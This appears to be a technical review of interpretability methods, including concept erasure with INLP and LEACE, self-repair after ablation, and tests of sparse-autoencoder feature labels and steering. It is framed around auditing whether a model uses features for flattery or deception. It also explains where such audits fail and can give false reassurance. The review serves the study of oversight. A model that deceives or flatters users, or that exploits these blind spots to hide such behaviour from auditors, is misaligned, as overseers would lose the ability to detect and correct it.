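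Kumar and colleagues checked this on trained classifiers. One predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Every training example had the same value of the concept, so learning it would not have helped the classifier. INLP should therefore not have changed its accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction correlated in the data used for INLP. Accuracy also fell below 60% for two tweet classifiers, with the author's gender and race as concepts. An auditor using amnesic probing would have concluded that all three models used the concepts. Hidden reliance on negation is unlikely to explain the contradiction classifier's drop, because its accuracy did not fall to chance when the INLP data had no such correlation.

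Random deletion does not guard against this error, because random directions rarely line up with the task's own feature. Deleting them therefore does less damage, and the false result passes the control. Restoring the label helps more, because a concept label that matches the task's answer 80% of the time can't by itself bring accuracy back much above 80%. An auditor can also balance the data so that concept and task do not correlate, or use a method such as SPLINCE, which, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. Both remedies work only for correlations that the auditor knows about.

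### Smaller edits

Much of what INLP deletes is unnecessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, as measured by standard training losses, if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. A removal method therefore only has to make the averages equal. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, does so with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For a property with two labels, the formula reduces to

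r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

Here δ is the difference between the two labels' average activations, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how much of δ the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount.

Suppose examples with different labels differ on average only in the first of two coordinates, μ is zero, each coordinate has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Ordinary projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), a mean squared change of 2. LEACE turns it into (x₂/2, x₂), a mean squared change of 1.5. LEACE keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts, since that part adds no information about the label beyond what x₂ provides.

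When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods led to different conclusions about where BERT uses the tags.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six original experiments. Mean projection takes the difference between the average activation for each label and the average for all the others, then removes those directions in a single projection. Each cell of the table below shows BERT's word accuracy after deleting the property, followed by a slash and its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before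 any deletion.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than deleting the property in two of the three cases, so those two results are not evidence of use. LEACE and mean projection passed the random control every time, and restoring the label brought accuracy to 96–97%. They also greatly changed the estimates of how much each property matters. The loss from deleting dependency labels fell from 85 points with INLP to 7 with LEACE, and the 45 part-of-speech tags became the most important of the three properties.

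These figures come from a single run on one small model, and the random control is a weak test when a method removes so few directions. Twelve random directions in a 768-dimensional space contain, on average, 1.6% of an activation's squared length, while the directions that separate parts of speech may contain far more. A stricter control would match the size of the edit as well as the number of directions.

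LEACE does not solve the problem Kumar and colleagues described either. It makes the averages under the two labels equal, which necessarily changes any task feature whose average differs between them. Its smaller edit limits the damage from deleting unrelated directions, but the auditor still has to account for the correlation between task features and the label.

### What linear removal leaves behind

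The opposite error can occur when the removal leaves some information about the concept behind. Suppose a coordinate is 0 when a text lacks a concept, and −1 or 1 equally often when the text has it. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. A later layer can still recover the concept by computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is 0 without the concept and 1 with it.

Even a linear score can remain informative by some measures. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a score can have the same average with and without the concept and still have an AUROC other than 0.5. If a score is always 0 for texts without the concept, and is −1 for 90% of texts with it and 9 for the other 10%, both averages are 0. But a text with the concept scores lower than a text without it 90% of the time, so reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.9.

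Elazar and colleagues saw signs of such traces in BERT. After they deleted a property at one layer, probes at later layers sometimes recovered it more accurately than before. They therefore treat INLP as only approximately removing the property. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear way of recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the activations are generated. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in something like encrypted form.

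If deleting a linear representation has no effect, that is evidence that the model doesn't use that representation at the place where the researcher deleted it. The model may still use the same information in another form.

### Usage probes for grammatical number

The experiments so far measure general word prediction, which may need a given property only occasionally. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tests BERT on a task that cannot be solved without the property being studied, grammatical number. BERT had to fill the gap in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", where "goes" is right and "go" is wrong. BERT does this well, so it must represent somewhere that "boy" is singular. The researchers wanted to know which of the directions that encode number BERT uses.

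They trained separate probes on nouns, on visible verbs and on hidden verbs, then applied INLP at the position of the subject or the gap. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points. Deleting random directions at these layers reduced accuracy by at most 1 point.

| Layer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number deleted at the subject | 27 | 28 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
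| Number deleted at the gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 |

The model needs information about grammatical number at the subject in early layers and at the gap in late layers. Lasri and colleagues conclude that this information moves from the subject to the gap during roughly the first eight layers.

The researchers also found that BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Deleting the verb directions at the subject or the noun directions at the gap did no harm. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number perfectly in both, and in hidden verbs. But deleting that probe's directions at the gap barely affected BERT. The probe had found directions that encode number there but that BERT hardly uses, although BERT certainly uses number. A dictionary feature labelled "plural" could likewise encode number in a direction the model hardly uses.

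The results at layer 8 show why removal experiments can miss information that a model uses. By that layer, grammatical number is easy to read at the gap, but deleting it there doesn't lower accuracy, and deleting it at the subject lowers accuracy by only 4 points. BERT still needs the information to choose the verb, so several tokens probably hold copies. When the researchers stopped the gap from attending directly to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they stopped every token from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40. Much of the information evidently travels through other words in the sentence, so deleting it at one token leaves the copies at the others in place.

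### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information (12 tags) from BERT, one layer at a time, with the input words visible. When they deleted it at any of the first seven layers, probes at later layers scored 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. Deletions in the upper layers left gaps of 17 to 46 points. Their main experiment avoids this problem because it edits the output of the last layer. Most SAE studies use middle layers, and an auditor working there has to allow for later layers rebuilding the deleted information.

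In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family compensates for removed layers. The model completed factual sentences, such as one about which sport a named player plays. For each layer, the researchers compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect, read with the logit lens, is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. Without compensation, removing a layer should lower the score by at least the layer's direct effect, since the removal may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less.

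In the detailed examples, ablating one attention layer led a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. Later MLP layers, which process each token separately, had been lowering the answer's score and now lowered it less. The model compensated in these ways even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

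Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An auditor who looked only at the output would put the head's contribution at less than half its true size.

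Self-repair appeared in every model family tested, on ordinary text as well as on special tasks. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the ablated head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. An auditor therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by a fixed factor.

Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the rescaling step before the unembedding. This step divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with its length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything else in the vector counts for more:

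Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the original score is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost contribution is 0.5, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling alone hides 0.19 of the loss, even if no later layer responds. The size of the effect depends on the ablation method. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a small model on the tokens where it mattered most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. The same arithmetic applies to an SAE feature, since removing one also changes the length of the residual stream vector.

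One way to deal with compensation is to delete the concept at every layer. Belrose and colleagues do this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to each layer's input in turn and fits each edit on activations that the earlier edits have already changed. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have made the concept seem more important than it is.

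Scrubbing raised the loss of another open model, Pythia 12B, from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.66). Testing a model this damaged can't show whether one behaviour depended on the concept, because the model has lost nearly all of its behaviours. Parts of speech are an unusually broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower ones.

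### A study that abandoned single-feature ablation

These problems have already changed how some researchers work with SAEs. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, represents the speaker when it answers as an assistant, plays a role or writes a story. They searched dictionaries of 65,000 features at three layers and kept 108 to 225 features per layer. They considered ablating each feature to learn its function, but decided against it because, in a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to.

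They give two reasons. First, dictionaries split concepts, and they estimate from work on other dictionaries that a concept typically occupies two or three features. Second, the model reads the same information at more than one token and can recover at one position what it has lost at another. They therefore steered each feature up and down, arguing that added signal shows up even when other features carry the same information.

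The second reason agrees with what Lasri and colleagues found in BERT, but the result of the check could also mean that some of the features are idle. Steering can't rule this out because, as Danilov and colleagues acknowledge, it takes the model outside its usual range of activations. They steered 50 random directions at the earliest of the three layers, and 36 also produced effects consistent enough to pass that stage of their selection, though most of these effects were hard to characterise. A researcher would have to remove the suspected duplicates together to tell whether they are redundant or idle.

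### Removing a feature, a group or the whole concept

For an auditor with a dictionary, "removing flattery" can mean three different edits. Using the notation for SAEs introduced earlier, they are:

- **One feature:** x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ
- **A group G of features:** x − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with the sum over the features in G
- **The whole linear concept:** r(x), the LEACE edit fitted on texts with and without flattery

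Each edit starts from the original activation x rather than the SAE's reconstruction, so the part of x that the SAE fails to capture stays unchanged unless the edit targets it.

Removing a feature can leave a signal along its direction if another feature overlaps with it. Suppose two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and strengths 2 and 1, so the activation is x = (2.6, 0.8). Ablating the first feature leaves (0.6, 0.8), so a later layer that reads d₁ still receives a signal of 0.6. Projecting out d₁ leaves (0, 0.8), which removes that signal but also removes part of the second feature.

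A group test needs a rule for choosing which features to remove together. Testing every pair among Danilov and colleagues' 225 features at the middle layer would take 25,200 ablations, and testing every trio would take far more. An auditor will usually select features by their labels or by how well they predict the concept, and may therefore leave out a duplicate with a misleading label. The control is to remove the same number of unrelated features of similar strength, because removing a large enough group will disturb the output whatever the features represent.

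LEACE finds the concept from labelled texts and needs no dictionary, so it can also remove information that the SAE does not reconstruct. It is therefore the broadest of the three edits and the least specific to the suspected feature. LEACE also differs from deleting a steering direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same when the activations have zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, but raw activations seldom meet these conditions.

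Running all three edits on the same behaviour tells the auditor more than any one of them:

| One feature removed | Group removed | Concept removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes | The behaviour depends on the feature for the tested inputs |
| No change | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes | Other features in the group can stand in for the one removed |
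| No change | No change | Behaviour changes | The model uses a part of the concept outside the group, or LEACE changed something correlated with it |
| No change | No change | No change | The behaviour does not depend on the linear concept here, or copies at other tokens, later layers or nonlinear traces make up for the loss |

If only the LEACE edit changes the behaviour, the auditor can restore the label to see whether its absence explains the loss, and refit the edit on texts where the concept no longer correlates with the task. If nothing changes, the auditor can repeat the removal at all tokens and over several layers. If the behaviour still persists, and the same edit disrupts another task known to need the concept, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model does not use the feature than a single ablation with no effect would provide.

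## Tests of feature labels across whole dictionaries

Removal experiments take time, and a dictionary can hold millions of features, so an auditor has to accept most labels without testing them. To find out how reliable the labels are, some researchers have looked for clean labels where training can't have produced them. Others have measured the effects of many features at once and counted how many features have any.

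Doubts about labels based on top-activating text predate SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues read the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer to find out what each neuron responds to. On one dataset, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles. On 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, its top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" and advised researchers to use several datasets. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Researchers hoped that SAE features would be cleaner units than neurons, but they still label features from the top passages in a chosen collection of text, which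 may be quite different from what the users of a fine-tuned model write.

### Labels for networks with random weights

If clean labels come from what a model learned, an untrained model should have few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some of the copies kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they replaced the token vectors in the trained model with random noise, drawn afresh each time a token appeared.

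They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label describing each feature, then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in passages activate the feature. Each label's score is the AUROC of these judgements. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

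A network with random weights can't flatter or deceive anyone, so its features have no such behaviour to contribute to. Their clean labels probably come from the text. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of the token's properties and the columns of D are the directions for those properties. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces

Wx = (WD)z

This is the same sparse list z, written along new directions, so an SAE may be able to recover it. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one possible mechanism but do not determine how much it explains. Their examples fit it well, since the random networks had easily described features for words such as "small", "tasks" and "papers".

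One measure did separate the two kinds of network. For each feature, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t in its top passages. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that is active only on "small" has an entropy of H = 0, and one that spreads evenly over eight words has H = 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as features became less attached to single words, but tended to stay low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that combined high entropy with a high-scoring label. The noise control also had high entropy, but its labels were poor.

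Heap and colleagues' result is about average label scores, which a dictionary can raise by including many features for single words. They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from a trained model, and they cite work on chess-playing transformers in which training considerably changed what SAEs found.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They began with artificial activations. Each was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They also gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

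When all the directions were equally common, three of four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text. All four designs accounted for 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. This suggests that an audit using SAEs may miss rare behaviours, though real concepts also occur together in ways that these artificial directions did not.

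For a real model there is no list of true directions to check against. Korznikov and colleagues instead trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions dᵢ that features write are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions eᵢ that features read are random and stay fixed, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
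- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dᵢ can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active features per token. The probing score is how accurately the best single feature predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing scores 0.50. For the editing score, the researchers copied selected feature values from one city to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris. The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

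| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model described 200 features from each dictionary, and a second copy of the model used the descriptions to guess which passages activate each feature. It was right 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and nearly as often, 88%, for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 70%.

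Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is a little generous. Their headline figures take the best baseline for each measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen rule also leaves a feature room to learn a good deal. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space rarely have a cosine beyond ±0.04.

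The frozen decoder is the more instructive baseline for an auditor. Its features write in random directions, yet the best ones predict concepts almost as well as trained features (0.69 against 0.72). A label depends on when the encoder activates a feature, while ablation and steering act through the feature's decoder direction, dᵢ. Good evidence about when a feature activates is therefore very weak evidence about what ablating or steering it will do. The editing scores don't show whether individual directions are good, because the researchers trained a mask to choose which features to copy, and a large enough group of poor directions can combine into a good edit.

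### Features for reasoning

A random sample of features may be a poor guide to the ones that researchers pick out with care. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that a standard method selects for one behaviour. The method compares texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with texts that do not, takes the maximum activation of each feature in each text, and ranks the features by

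d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 features as candidates. An auditor who compares deceptive transcripts with honest ones is doing much the same thing.

But reasoning texts also have their own vocabulary, with words such as "wait", "but" and "let". Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In some trials they added three single tokens, and in others short phrases or tokens with their usual context. Across 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, the insertions activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates.

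For the remaining candidates, a language model searched for counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and reworded reasoning passages so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated it. No candidate passed every test. In a small study, steering with the features barely changed the model's benchmark results.

Sparsity helps to explain this. Ma and colleagues model an activation as

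h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is random variation spread over k − 1 other directions, which stands for the many ways of phrasing and ordering an argument. With a perfect dictionary and a sparsity penalty of λ, the best code shrinks every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and discards those smaller than that.

With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and k − 1 = 100, the cue and the variation start with equal energy (average squared length). The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its energy. The variation has 100 coordinates with a typical size of 0.1. Only about five of them exceed the cutoff of 0.2, and those shrink too, so the variation keeps about 1% of its energy. A feature that "separates reasoning from other text" may therefore carry the cue and very little of the reasoning, even when the activation contained both.

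The test is severe. It classifies each candidate by the strongest effect of any insertion method, and because it scores a text by its maximum activation, one inserted word can be enough to produce a strong effect. A persistent search for counterexamples will also defeat most classifiers. So the study is good evidence that a single feature doesn't reliably detect reasoning in these models, and weaker evidence about whether the models represent reasoning at all. It also doesn't show that the features are unused. If a feature labelled "reasoning" really tracks the word "wait", the label is wrong, but the model may still use the feature, perhaps to begin a correction.

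### Entries that stay silent

Bal deliberately degraded a toy dictionary by allowing 13 active features per activation instead of 4, and 17 of 22 entries (77%) were silent. Each of the 17 was the best match for a concept, however poor that match was, and only one, at 0.92, passed the recovery bar of 0.90. Bal's abstract wrongly describes all 17 as having passed it.

Bal later retrained both dictionaries with fixed random seeds and a single processing thread. In the degraded dictionary, 18 concepts now qualified, and the matching entry was silent for 3 of them (17%). The well-trained dictionary again had 2 silent matches out of 22 (9%). On a Windows build of the same software, the degraded dictionary had 4 silent matches out of 19, because one entry was so close to the activation cutoff that rounding errors determined whether it was active.

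These silent entries were not borderline matches. Their cosine similarities with the true directions ran from 0.986 to 0.9998. Bal distinguishes two ways in which an entry can fail:

- A **read-inert** entry is never active when its concept is present. Watching it reveals nothing, and removing it changes nothing.
- A **write-inert** entry does not move the concept's output when a researcher forces it on.

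When the network stores two concepts at opposite ends of one line, a dictionary entry can be inactive for one of them and still change that concept's output when pushed. Entry 78 in the well-trained dictionary matched one such pair. It was active on every test input for the first concept, and removing it changed that concept's output 535 times as much as the average change in the other concepts' outputs. The entry was never active for the second concept, so removing it had no effect there. But when Bal pushed the entry in the negative direction, the second concept's output rose 310 times as much as the others changed.

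Bal's toy network is supposed to output all 22 concepts, so it uses them. The percentages therefore measure how often the dictionary misses a concept that the network uses. In an audit, such a miss would probably give false reassurance.

Bal also tried a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI. The true directions were not available, so Bal estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts from eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not, and lowered the matching threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts met the threshold, and one of them had a silent entry. Bal reports this as 14%, but with only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 58%. The other 76 concepts may be more informative about dictionaries, because none had a good match and a single entry was the nearest match for eight different subjects, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

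### A wider dictionary

A developer who wants to miss fewer concepts can train a larger dictionary. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, asked how many of the extra features affect the output. They used seven published dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, all with a similar number of features active per token. Removing each feature in turn would have been too slow, so they estimated its effect as

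effectᵢ = average of |fᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂fᵢ|

where L measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. The derivative is the slope of L as the feature changes, so multiplying it by the feature's strength gives a straight-line estimate of the feature's contribution.

| | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
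| Features active on the test text | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Features above the effect threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

By these counts, the share of active features with an effect above the threshold fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. If that holds generally, an auditor using a larger dictionary has many more labels to read, and a smaller share of them matter.

The 2% at the starting width follows from how Sarkar and Deka set the threshold. They put it at the 98th percentile of effects in the smallest dictionary, so 2% of the 16,384 features, or 328, had to pass. They kept that threshold for the wider dictionaries, so only the growth from 328 to 1,427 is a measurement. For comparisons between models, they set a new percentile threshold each time. Gemma and Llama had 97.95% and 97.86% of active features below it, but this close agreement follows almost entirely from the method, and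 neither figure measures the share of features that a model ignores.

Even the growth figure depends on the threshold. Sarkar and Deka decided in advance to call the result robust if growth stayed below tenfold at four or more of five thresholds. It stayed below tenfold at only three, and they report the test as failed. At a tenth of the original threshold, the number of features with an effect grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number of active features. An appendix describes another set of thresholds at which growth stayed between 4.0-fold and 4.7-fold, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth that the main test found at 0.3 of the original threshold. The safest reading is that the number of features with large effects grows more slowly than the number of active features, while the number with small effects may not.

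The estimate is also a weak point. It ranked features much as patching did, with a correlation of 0.84, but its correlation with the effect of setting a feature to zero was only 0.36. Its correlation with the effect of replacing a feature with its average was 0.19, too low to distinguish from no correlation. A feature below the threshold might therefore still matter in a removal test.

Sarkar and Deka also checked whether features with large effects have cleaner labels. A small language model rated the coherence of 20 features with the largest effects and 20 controls on a scale from 1 to 5. The features with large effects scored 0.15 points lower on average. The test is inconclusive because it used only 40 features and one small model as the judge, but it gives no sign that an auditor could find the influential features by choosing the most coherent ones.

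### Features for single tokens

The best evidence that labelled features matter comes from the simplest ones, which respond to one word and its variants. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* Such features also make random networks look interpretable, and Ma and colleagues found that many features labelled "reasoning" were of this kind. A single-word feature's label is hard to dispute, and the obvious effect to measure is the change in that word's score.

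Cho and colleagues removed these single-token features one at a time and recorded how much the word's score fell. They tested every layer in seven combinations of model and dictionary, 208 layers in all. In 178 layers, removing them lowered the score significantly more than removing other features of similar strength, after correction for the number of tests.

The researchers chose features whose direction dᵢ points towards the word's own vector, so subtracting the feature should lower the word's score almost automatically, at least near the output. To test whether this selection alone explained the result, they ran a further comparison with features that point towards a word's vector to a similar degree. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

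The 178 is a count of layers, and it does not mean that 86% of the features matter. A layer can pass because its single-token features have a larger effect as a group, even if many of them do very little. For individual features, Cho and colleagues report how often removal moved the word's score by more than 0.1, which changes the odds of the word by about a tenth:

| Kind of word | Features that moved the score by more than 0.1 |
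|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 58% |
| Function words | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 9% |

Content nouns make up about half of the 26,594 features in this analysis. For most of these, then, the label is right, but removing the feature has little effect on the model by this measure. The effect also depends on layer depth. In Gemma 2 2B, removals in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as removals in the first quarter, although the early removals disturbed more of the layers that followed.

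The results depended on the choice of dictionary, even within one model. In Gemma 3 1B, removing the features had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with dictionaries from GemmaScope, a collection published by Google DeepMind, and in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK dictionaries that other researchers had trained. An auditor who used only GemmaScope might have concluded that the features were mostly unused in layers where tests with the BatchTopK dictionaries found effects.

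In the dictionaries for Llama models, the word stayed within twice its earlier rank in a logit-lens reading at the same layer after removal for 96–98% of features, compared with 62–71% for GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models. Other features in the Llama dictionaries evidently point to the same word, and this redundancy, like self-repair, can hide a feature's use. Both the models and the dictionaries differ in this comparison, so it can't show which is responsible. In a controlled test on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the rule that decides which features are active shifted the results in the opposite direction from the comparison of published dictionaries. Cho and colleagues therefore think the likely cause is the rest of the training recipe, such as the text and the dictionary width.

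Features can also matter for tasks more complex than producing one word. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes experiments that removed small groups of features linked to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary design. In one, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The researchers had selected the task-linked features for their role in the tasks and removed them together, so redundancy hid less of the effect.

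### How common idle features are

Any percentage of idle features has the form

idle share = (features in S with an effect on B below ε, measured on texts T) / (features in S)

where S is the set of features under test, B is the behaviour and ε is the smallest effect that counts. The dictionary and the method of removal matter as well. Bal's S contains one matched entry per concept, while Sarkar and Deka's contains every feature that is active on general text. Cho and colleagues take B to be the score of a single word. Averaging their percentages would be meaningless.

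The choice of test texts alone can change whether a feature appears to be used. Sarkar and Deka took 56 features of a small Pythia model that earlier work had linked to subject-verb agreement. When they ranked all 32,768 features in the dictionary by effect on sentences that require agreement, 55 of the 56 were in the top 5%. On general text, the same method recovered only 4% of them. An auditor who tested only ordinary prompts would have dismissed nearly all of these features as unused. The same could happen with a feature that matters only when a customer mentions a competitor.

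If 56 features carry most of one skill, as in that example, more than 99% of the dictionary is idle for that skill. Idle features are certainly common in this sense, but most of them have nothing to do with verbs, so no auditor would suspect them. None of these studies measured the rate that matters for an audit, which is the share of idle features among those that match the suspicious concept and are active while the fine-tuned model misbehaves.

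The closest evidence concerns the scores that researchers use to pick features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the weight that a probe gives a feature with the estimated effect of steering it. For features that one such score selected, the median estimated effect was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe's weight, depending on the model. In about a third of the selected cases for ablation in GPT-2 and Gemma models, the estimated effect was noticeable even though the probe implied almost none. An auditor therefore can't estimate a feature's effect, even roughly, from how strongly it matches a concept, and a weak match is no reason to rule the feature out.

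## Steering and patching experiments that mislead

A feature's match with a concept is a poor guide to its effect, so the natural next step is to change the feature and watch the output. Steering tests only whether changing the feature can control the output. A model can respond to a large change in a feature that it never uses on ordinary inputs, so an auditor who amplifies a "flattery" feature and gets a more flattering model may wrongly conclude that the model normally uses that feature. Patching seems safer because it copies a value that the model itself has computed, but it can mislead too.

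### Features that detect and features that drive output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track patterns in a model's input, from output features, which have a clear effect on its output. They give each feature an input score and an output score, both using the top 20 tokens on its logit-lens list. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also among those 20.

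For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the strength of the most active feature at that point. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature raised minus P without it.

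One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering it hard made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate steering, the model wrote fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

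Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, most had low input scores and high output scores. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, and few features anywhere scored high on both. A label based on top-activating passages is therefore likely to describe what a feature detects, even when the feature's effect on the output is different or very small.

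Neither score measures whether the model uses a feature. The output score measures only whether the feature promotes its own logit-lens tokens as the next word. The "primary" feature fails that test, but the model may well use it to predict "school". A high output score comes from steering the feature very strongly on an unrelated prompt, so it is evidence that the feature can be used to control the output.

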